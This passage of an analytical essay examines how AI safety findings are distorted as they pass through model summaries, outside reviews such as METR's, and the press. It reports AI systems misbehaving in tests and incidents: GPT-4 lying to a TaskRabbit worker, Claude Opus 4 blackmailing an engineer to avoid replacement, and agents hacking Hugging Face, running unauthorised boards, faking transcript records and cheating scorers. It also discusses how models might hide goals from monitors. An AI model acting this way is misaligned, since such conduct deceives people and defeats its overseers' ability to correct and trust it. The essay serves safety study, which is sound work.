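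These figures fit MacKenzie's trough well, but they are weaker evidence about how claims change when people pass them on. Feynman did not show that the managers had started from the engineers' estimates and made them more favourable. The official figure may have come separately from what the programme needed to be true, in which case it was not a distorted version of those estimates.

The night before the launch provides a better example of uncertainty absorption. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because they were worried about the rubber seals in the joints. Their managers overruled them and told NASA that the company supported the launch. According to the commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers had originally advised against it or that they still objected. The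 officials had received the company's recommendation without the evidence that would have led them to question it.

### Language models as relays

Many people now ask a language model, an AI system that generates text, to summarise or simplify a document, which makes the model an intermediary. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often such rewriting changes the certainty expressed. They used 397 sentences that reported scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a phrase such as "suggests" or "compatible with". Five models paraphrased all the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones as news, and simplified the medical ones for patients.

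Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each sentence was more certain, with no label showing which was the original. It compared each pair twice, in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for the text it read first. If it chose a different version each time, the pair counted as a tie.

Belem and colleagues tested whether this judge could stand in for people by asking 129 people to rate 240 of the pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, the judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.47, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.34. The judge is therefore about as good as a human rater, but human raters do not agree much about certainty, so some of the recorded changes are probably noise. This noise should produce about as many apparent increases as decreases, so it distorts the total more than the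 direction.

The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences when they only had to paraphrase them, and 44% to 75% when they rewrote them as news. The same judge found a change in only 24% of the news sentences that human journalists had written about the same findings. This suggests that the judge and the conventions of science news do not fully explain the models' rates. The comparison was not controlled, however, because the journalists may have had more context and different aims.

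The rates were lower for medical sentences, from 12.5% to 38%. In one case, a radiologist had written that lung disease was one possible explanation for an unusual space behind a patient's breastbone. A model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease without qualification, which might lead a doctor to treat the disease too soon.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On scientific text, three of the five did so, while GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced. On medical text, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. In the scientific set, four of the models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones, so the general pattern was not simply a result of hedged sentences having more room to become certain.

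A bias towards dropping hedges makes confident wording less informative. Suppose a model turns 30% of hedged sentences into flat statements and leaves flat statements alone. A flat statement in its output then favours the original having been flat by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. An intermediary that sometimes invents test results limits the evidential force of its reports in the same way.

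It is unclear why models strengthen claims. Belem and colleagues measured the models' beliefs about the scientific claims and found no meaningful connection between those beliefs and which claims the models strengthened. Models may have learned from their training texts that science journalism sounds confident. Training that rewards decisive answers could also contribute.

### Five rewrites and a hundred translations

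Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times. Most of the change in scientific sentences came at the first rewrite, but medical sentences kept gaining certainty with further rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed.

The two results are more alike than they look, because even with medical text, the first rewrite raised as many sentences as the next four together. If each rewrite had independently raised a fifth of the sentences not yet affected, the total after five would have been 67%. Instead it rose from 20% after the first to 40% after the fifth, so each later rewrite raised only about 7% of the remaining sentences on average. The medical sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words, which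 may be why the model still had some to remove in later rewrites.

The facts can also change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. The facts stayed fairly accurate when the other language was French, but degraded several times faster when it was Thai. When the chain ran through four languages and alternated between two models, another model judged that only about 5% of the facts survived ten rounds.

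One text began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The text still contained the number 50,000, but the currency had changed and the number no longer described the car's value. Laplace's formula leaves out this kind of error. A test score could likewise be repeated correctly but attributed to the wrong test.

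Numbers can also lose their hedges when a model passes them on. Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 describe a chart and then draw a new one from the description. One bar in the original was labelled ">19" because the source gave only a lower limit. ChatGPT labelled the bar 19.1 in its later version, which looks more precise but is less accurate. Both models also corrected a typing error in the name of a data source without mentioning it. A reader with only the final version could not have discovered any of these changes. The demonstration used a single chart, so it gives no error rate. The paper focuses on blind readers, who may have no way to check a model's description against the image.

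### What instructions can do

How often a model makes errors when it passes on a message also depends on its instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human groups, re-ran a telephone game in which a message passed through a chain of 15 copies of a model. The original experimenters had told each copy to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The new version gave that instruction to 100 chains, gave another 100 no instruction about accuracy, and told a further 100 to be as inaccurate as possible.

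The message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate. The audit found no statistically significant difference between the chains with no instruction and those told to be inaccurate, but a P value of 0.079 is poor evidence that they were equally bad. The measure was also coarse. It scored the overall similarity of two texts, and a sentence that loses the word "may" is still very similar to the original. All the chains used GPT-3.5, which was several years old by then.

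More specific instructions help models preserve certainty somewhat better. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. These instructions reduced the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases, and from 64% to 42% for news. The request to keep the level of certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

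That balance helps readers who care only about the average across many summaries, but it does little for someone who reads just one. About 40% of the sentences still sounded too certain or too uncertain, and the reader couldn't tell which ones.

Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, may affect facts and certainty differently. Mohamed and colleagues found that at a temperature near zero, a chain lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that degradation is inevitable. Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness changed certainty more often, mostly upwards. The results are compatible if a model's most probable wording keeps the facts but sounds more confident than the original. If so, lowering the temperature to make a summary more accurate could also make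 it overconfident.

### Stronger models

Mohamed and colleagues used only models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so we can infer little from their figures about how a leading model would translate. Belem and colleagues tried larger models, but only for single rewrites on two of the tasks. The table shows how often each model raised or lowered the certainty of a sentence, with the smallest model in each family first.

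| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Medical: raised | Medical: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23% | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 24% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

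Larger Claude models inflated the news sentences less often than the smallest one, but deflated about as many. GPT-5.4 changed almost the same share of news sentences as GPT-5.4-nano, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. On medical text, size made no consistent difference. A stronger model can therefore pass claims on more accurately, less accurately or with a different bias. Companies have released stronger models since these tests. The tests also don't show whether a larger model would inflate medical text over five rewrites, because only the five original models took part in that experiment.

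Nearly all of these results are for single sentences, while people mostly ask for summaries of whole documents. In a first attempt at measuring summaries of this kind, Belem and colleagues found changes in 15% to 25% of the claims from academic abstracts, and the models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not yet checked their whole-document method against human judgement.

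None of the experiments used a safety report, although researchers already use models to analyse transcripts of AI incidents. System cards, like radiology reports, describe particular observations with careful hedges. If the medical claims kept gaining certainty because they were so densely hedged, a safety claim could also keep gaining certainty after the first rewrite.

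## What does an outside reviewer add to a developer's safety claim?

The reviewer in the running example only repeated the developer's result. Real reviewers often do more, and the evidence they add depends on which of four things they do:

- Repeat the developer's statement. This adds nothing to the system card.
- Judge the developer's argument. The reviewer asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This gives no new test result, but it may show that a finding is weaker evidence than the developer thought. The reviewer's questions can also bring out facts that the developer omitted or got wrong.
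- Review the method. The reviewer looks for ways in which the test could miss a dangerous model. If the developer corrects such a fault and runs the test again, the result is better evidence. Halving the chance of a false "below" would double the ratio of the test in the example, from 18 to 36.
- Run its own test. This gives a second result, whose likelihood ratio multiplies the developer's if the two tests are independent.

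OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and "probing" by subject experts, who try a model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey about it. All three count as third-party assessment, so a reader can't tell from that phrase alone whether anyone outside the company ran a test.

### The review of gpt-oss

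Anyone can download and retrain OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the model, OpenAI retrained it for dangerous tasks to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the level it calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and published its account in October 2025.

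OpenAI set the scope of METR's review. A recommendation qualified only if it would improve the tests or add new ones, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The transcripts OpenAI first shared came from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had tried out the method.

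METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said in its model card that it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented and one urgent recommendation as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. Both totals understate OpenAI's response, because it fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations.

Two of those five concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, so a model's classification could depend on this one test. OpenAI fixed faults in the test that had inflated scores and trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors to better prepare it for the questions.

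The sixth urgent recommendation was to state clearly what would make a model "High". OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

Registering a threshold in advance prevents a developer from moving it after seeing the score, but outsiders who never see the threshold can't confirm that it was registered in advance. The review therefore gives readers more reason to trust OpenAI's scores than the verdict OpenAI drew from them. A verdict of "below" is no evidence if the developer could always move the threshold above the score. METR suggests that developers who update their thresholds could show them to reviewers before running the tests.

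OpenAI says the scope was narrow because the experiments are expensive. Few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise to retrain a large model in this way, so it was more useful for outsiders to criticise the method than to repeat the work. That is a good reason for METR not to have run the tests itself, but it doesn't explain why METR couldn't see the thresholds, which can be read without special equipment.

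METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions but did lead it to make one material edit. OpenAI, which treats its drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. The mention was in METR's discussion of the thresholds, the subject of the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met. Readers can't tell whether the missing detail was damaging or trivial, and they know about it only because METR described the edit in a footnote.

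### Half of a safety test

A developer's report may not support its conclusion because its thresholds are undisclosed or because it covers only half of the question. A model can be safe to release because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it reliably refuses to share it, and these need separate tests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one kind of test. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but did not report how well the safeguards worked. Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta wrote only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do.

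Bowen and colleagues tested four models on questions about hazardous chemistry and then on realistic requests for help with chemical weapons.

| Model | Correct answers on hazardous chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The chemistry questions alone would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1. The requests alone would not distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a safety evaluation, and newer models have long since replaced all four models. A finding that a model is "below" a threshold could mislead in the same way if the report doesn't say which kind of test produced it.

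### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Anthropic has published several reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed them, mainly judging Anthropic's arguments. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed that it was low.

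Some of METR's objections amount to saying that a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio close to one. Anthropic had cited users' ability to trick Opus 4 into misbehaving as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that this is barely any evidence about complex tasks, because a capable model can also be easy to trick.

The most valuable result of METR's review came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts unwritten, which makes the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.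 Reading the report more carefully could not have revealed this error, because the report relied on the same mistaken belief.

METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview could easily have missed a problem that only a few people in the company knew about.

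The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covered Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Because the model might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial, METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 could hardly hide harmful goals from those tests. METR added evidence from its own tests, in which it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating 19 times and Opus 4.5 five times, though it had looked for cheating differently in each. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

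The third, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, followed in May 2026. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees how likely the model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

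Five of the 16 participants had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's March review repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers. While preparing its next review, METR asked about the follow-up and learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR corrected the count in that review, but the error shows that even a careful reviewer doesn't check every statement it repeats.

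METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because no public reports had shown the model automating an important field of research. All three reviews agree with Anthropic about the level of risk, but METR's does not endorse Anthropic's report. A news story that said only "METR agrees" would leave out this difference.

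Readers can also count the same evidence twice. They may already know that Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a disaster, and if they have allowed for that, they should not treat METR's agreement as wholly new evidence. The lack of a disaster is also stronger evidence for some claims than for others. If Opus 4.6 could do the work of researchers, someone would probably have noticed within a few months. But a model that hid its goals and waited for a better opportunity could go just as long without causing an incident.

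The reviews also improved the reports they assessed. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. If readers see only the final versions, they may think the developer needed less correction than it did. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR published reviews of both the original and the revised version, and recommended reading the review of the original.

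### Passages that only the reviewer can read

For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR the full text and the redacted version it planned to publish. METR assessed how much the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. They concerned topics such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data.

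The redacted passages that mattered most to METR's assessment described how much more computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on this information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, and it thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details. But METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power, so it took their accuracy on trust and judged whether they would support Anthropic's argument. Readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's figures.

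METR examined the Opus 4.6 redactions closely enough to dispute the reason given for one of them. Anthropic had removed one of five passages for "public safety reasons", and METR thought Anthropic should have mentioned operational security too. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. This kind of check shows readers that the redactions don't hide anything that would change the conclusion, but it covers only what the developer wrote and then removed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the things it explained in private correspondence.

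Some of those private explanations changed METR's opinion. Anthropic told METR that there were methodological problems with SHADE-Arena, an experiment that tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic also said that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. In other cases, METR dropped an objection after a private reply and could tell readers only that the reply had satisfied it.

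METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public data and staff interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could discuss. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

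ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. The second reason is unusually strong here because the report was about the dangers of rapid progress. But a developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing finding could give the same reason, and readers would have to trust METR to tell the difference.

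A summary can't fully replace this evidence either. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both organisations were uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can only read METR's interpretation.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day, relying on the same access. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had assessed another part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the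 report to go on. Both are METR reviews of the same document, but they are very different evidence of how much was checked.

### What an auditor takes on trust

Readers could compare reviews more easily if reviewers stated their assumptions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that should be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

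| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of the company's statements | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | That the areas it samples are representative, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | Problems in areas it did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
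| 3 | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | That no unknown method of evasion or flaw in the cryptography exists | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give these costs as rough estimates. In January 2026, they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the other two might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

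The second column limits the strength of an audit's evidence, much as a relay's inventions do. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer with a dangerous model would successfully deceive a Level 1 auditor, the audit's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. More tests of the same kind would not raise this limit. The auditor would need a way to detect the deception, such as records of computing power that would reveal a hidden training run.

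Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the pilot sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. Three of them work at METR, but the classification isn't flattering, since Level 1 is the weakest of the four levels. METR's November 2026 assessment had some features of Level 2, including longer access and staff interviews, but Level 2 also requires auditors to rely mainly on evidence they gather directly.

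An accurate audit of one model can also mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers have many models at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions than the public product. METR's May review, for example, covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Readers who took it as a verdict on Anthropic's models in general would have applied it to a system that neither Anthropic's report nor the review discussed.

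### Payment, access and the right to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

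A reviewer that refuses payment from developers avoids one conflict of interest but still has another, because it depends on them for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and other non-public information, and had no right to approve the final report. But METR's need for good working relationships with them affected the project's design and some of its decisions during the work. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

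Despite these pressures, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though the agents could not have made these deployments hard to stop. But any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have disclosed it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

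Developers can also have formal control over what a reviewer publishes. The contract terms OpenAI has released require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and also make the terms themselves confidential. Anthropic could veto METR's March and May reviews outright, but vetoed neither. METR describes these as pilot arrangements and wants developers' control to cover only redactions in future.

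A developer with only one reviewer can veto every critical report without weakening the favourable ones as evidence. The veto does more harm if the developer hires several reviewers and lets only the favourable ones publish.

Pressure to soften a review is worse, because it can turn a critical finding into a favourable one. Like the eager relay, a reviewer that softened one critical result in ten into "below" would cut the likelihood ratio of its favourable reports from 18 to 6.3. Its critical reports would keep their full strength, because the reviewer has no incentive to invent problems. So when a reviewer depends on a developer's goodwill, "we think the threshold may have been crossed" is stronger evidence than "we agree that the risk is low" from a test of the same quality.

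Brundage and colleagues recommend protections including waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and rules to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. At the third level and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Someone other than the company's managers could also commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

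## What happens to safety findings on their way to the press and to legislators?

Legislators, like most of the public, often hear of a safety finding from a news story rather than from a review like METR's. We can trace a few AI cases step by step, as researchers did with health news, because the people who ran or investigated the tests published what they saw.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

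Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. During one run, GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs.

OpenAI described the exchange in its report on the model. In that account, GPT-4 messages a worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asks, with a laughing reaction, whether it is a robot. GPT-4, "when prompted to reason out loud", reasons that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse. It then claims to have a vision impairment. The account ends with the words "The human then provides the results."

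The evaluators' own notes, in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, show how much of this came from people.

| Part of the run | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| The task of hiring someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service | The evaluators' prompt |
| A TaskRabbit login, the false name "Mary Brown" and a debit card with $250 | The evaluators' prompt |
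| The job description and the offer of $20 | GPT-4 |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | A researcher, on GPT-4's commands |
| The idea of asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's own reasoning |
| The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the excuse | GPT-4 |

The worker opened the account without asking any awkward questions. GPT-4 then tried to log in to check the account and encountered a CAPTCHA. It reasoned that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, although its prompt stated that it could not process images. The researcher replaced this reasoning with the thought that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to the worker. The worker asked the question about robots after the first puzzle, when the site presented a second one. The CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 submitted the second answer, and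 the researcher ended the run.

The Alignment Research Center explains that, at the time, it let people help the model when it was stuck for a fairly trivial reason, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. In its later work, people no longer helped a model that got stuck.

Each line of OpenAI's account is true, but the account leaves out the researcher's earlier hint and GPT-4's eventual failure. These omissions matter more for some claims than for others. The run is excellent evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie nobody had asked for, since it did so, though one run can't show how often it would. The run is slight evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could, on its own, recruit a person to get past a CAPTCHA, because GPT-4 needed a hint and still didn't get past it.

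The headlines tended to combine the two claims. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human* presents the lie as the way GPT-4 hired the worker, but GPT-4 told the lie after the worker had finished the original job. The Independent's *'No, I'm not a robot'* says the model tricked the worker "into thinking it is human". The notes record only that the worker sent the next answer, and don't show whether the worker believed the excuse.

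Business Insider kept OpenAI's phrase about prompting the model to reason out loud, which the other headlines and summaries were too short to include. But it called the evaluator "the company's Alignment Research Center", which made an outside test look like an internal one. A reader judging how far OpenAI's interests had affected the result would have been wrong about who ran the test.

Later versions were even less faithful to the original. The Telegraph changed the model's claim of a vision impairment into posing as a blind person. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* describes GPT-4 as pretending to be "a blind worker" on the site, which makes it the worker rather than the client.

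Vice's article was more careful than its headline. It said that some details of the experiment were unclear, that the evaluators had used an earlier version of the model, and that they had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources. Vice also asked the head of the Alignment Research Center for comment but got no immediate reply. A reply might have revealed the researcher's hint while the story was still news.

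The AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* preserves the press version. It lists two reports, the Telegraph's story and OpenAI's document, but omits the evaluators' notes. Both reports describe the same run, so they are not separate evidence. The database also dates the incident to 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4. This is the date of the news, since the test took place before the launch. Anyone who used the entry to study when models began to deceive people would have the wrong date and an incomplete account of the test.

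Corrections can also distort a story. The blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* recovers most of the missing facts and argues that a fair researcher would have stopped the run instead of overriding the model's reasoning. But it goes further than the notes support. It puts "lie" in quotation marks, although GPT-4 made a false statement after reasoning that it should make up an excuse. The researcher had sent GPT-4 back to the worker but hadn't told it what to say. The post also says that getting the 2Captcha account was the only task GPT-4 was initially given, although the prompt had set a wider objective of autonomous replication.

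### A blackmail scenario with two options

The evaluators' notes on TaskRabbit were in a separate document that few journalists could have seen. With Claude Opus 4, the most important limit was in the same passage as the result. Anthropic's 2025 system card describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

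Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. According to the system card, when the model had ethical ways to argue for its survival, such as pleading with decision-makers, it strongly preferred them.

Headlines that said the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline left out this restriction. They also made a fictional engineer sound real. The model chose blackmail 84% of the time in a scenario that was built to draw out that choice and offered only one alternative. That figure doesn't measure how often the model would choose blackmail if it could also send a polite email, let alone in ordinary use. The result does show that the model was capable of choosing blackmail, much as the TaskRabbit run showed that GPT-4 was capable of lying.

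### From agent transcripts to the investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on many agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other AI systems analysed the agents' transcripts, and the findings went to outside investigators, then through OpenAI's review, and then to the press and Congress.

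*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside investigators' account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board that the agents had set up without permission.

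Some of the original evidence was already unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the record show a command or output that differed from the real one. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, and they say they might have missed subtler ones.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process), so the investigators had other agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another made up differences between two datasets.

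In a more worrying failure, an analysis agent summarised an episode in which another agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a description that made it look harmless. The summary did not spell out that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call it "substantially misleading". They had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analyst was lying. They think GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

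In a thread summarising the report, Greenblatt (2026) gives one of its most reassuring findings, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". He gives a malicious change with a misleading description as a representative example of the worst cases. The investigators had searched the transcripts for such behaviour.

Suppose the analysts flag 90% of the transcripts in which an agent deceived people, and never flag an innocent one. An unflagged transcript then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for deception, which is good evidence that the agent deceived no one. If sympathetic analysts flag only half of the deceptive transcripts, the ratio is 0.5, and the lack of a flag is only weak evidence. The investigators caught one misleading summary, but they don't know how many they missed.

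Another figure changed with the search instructions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Looser searches, some of which also counted other kinds of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. A newspaper could quote either figure accurately, but its readers' impressions would differ greatly depending on which one it chose.

### What the investigators could not examine

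OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators found that it had, because perhaps 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. The agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the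 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators also couldn't query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. They could read what the model had done, but couldn't change the test to see whether it would do the same again.

OpenAI then reviewed the text and could remove anything that was not public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, which paraphrases some of the others in curly brackets. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They say that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

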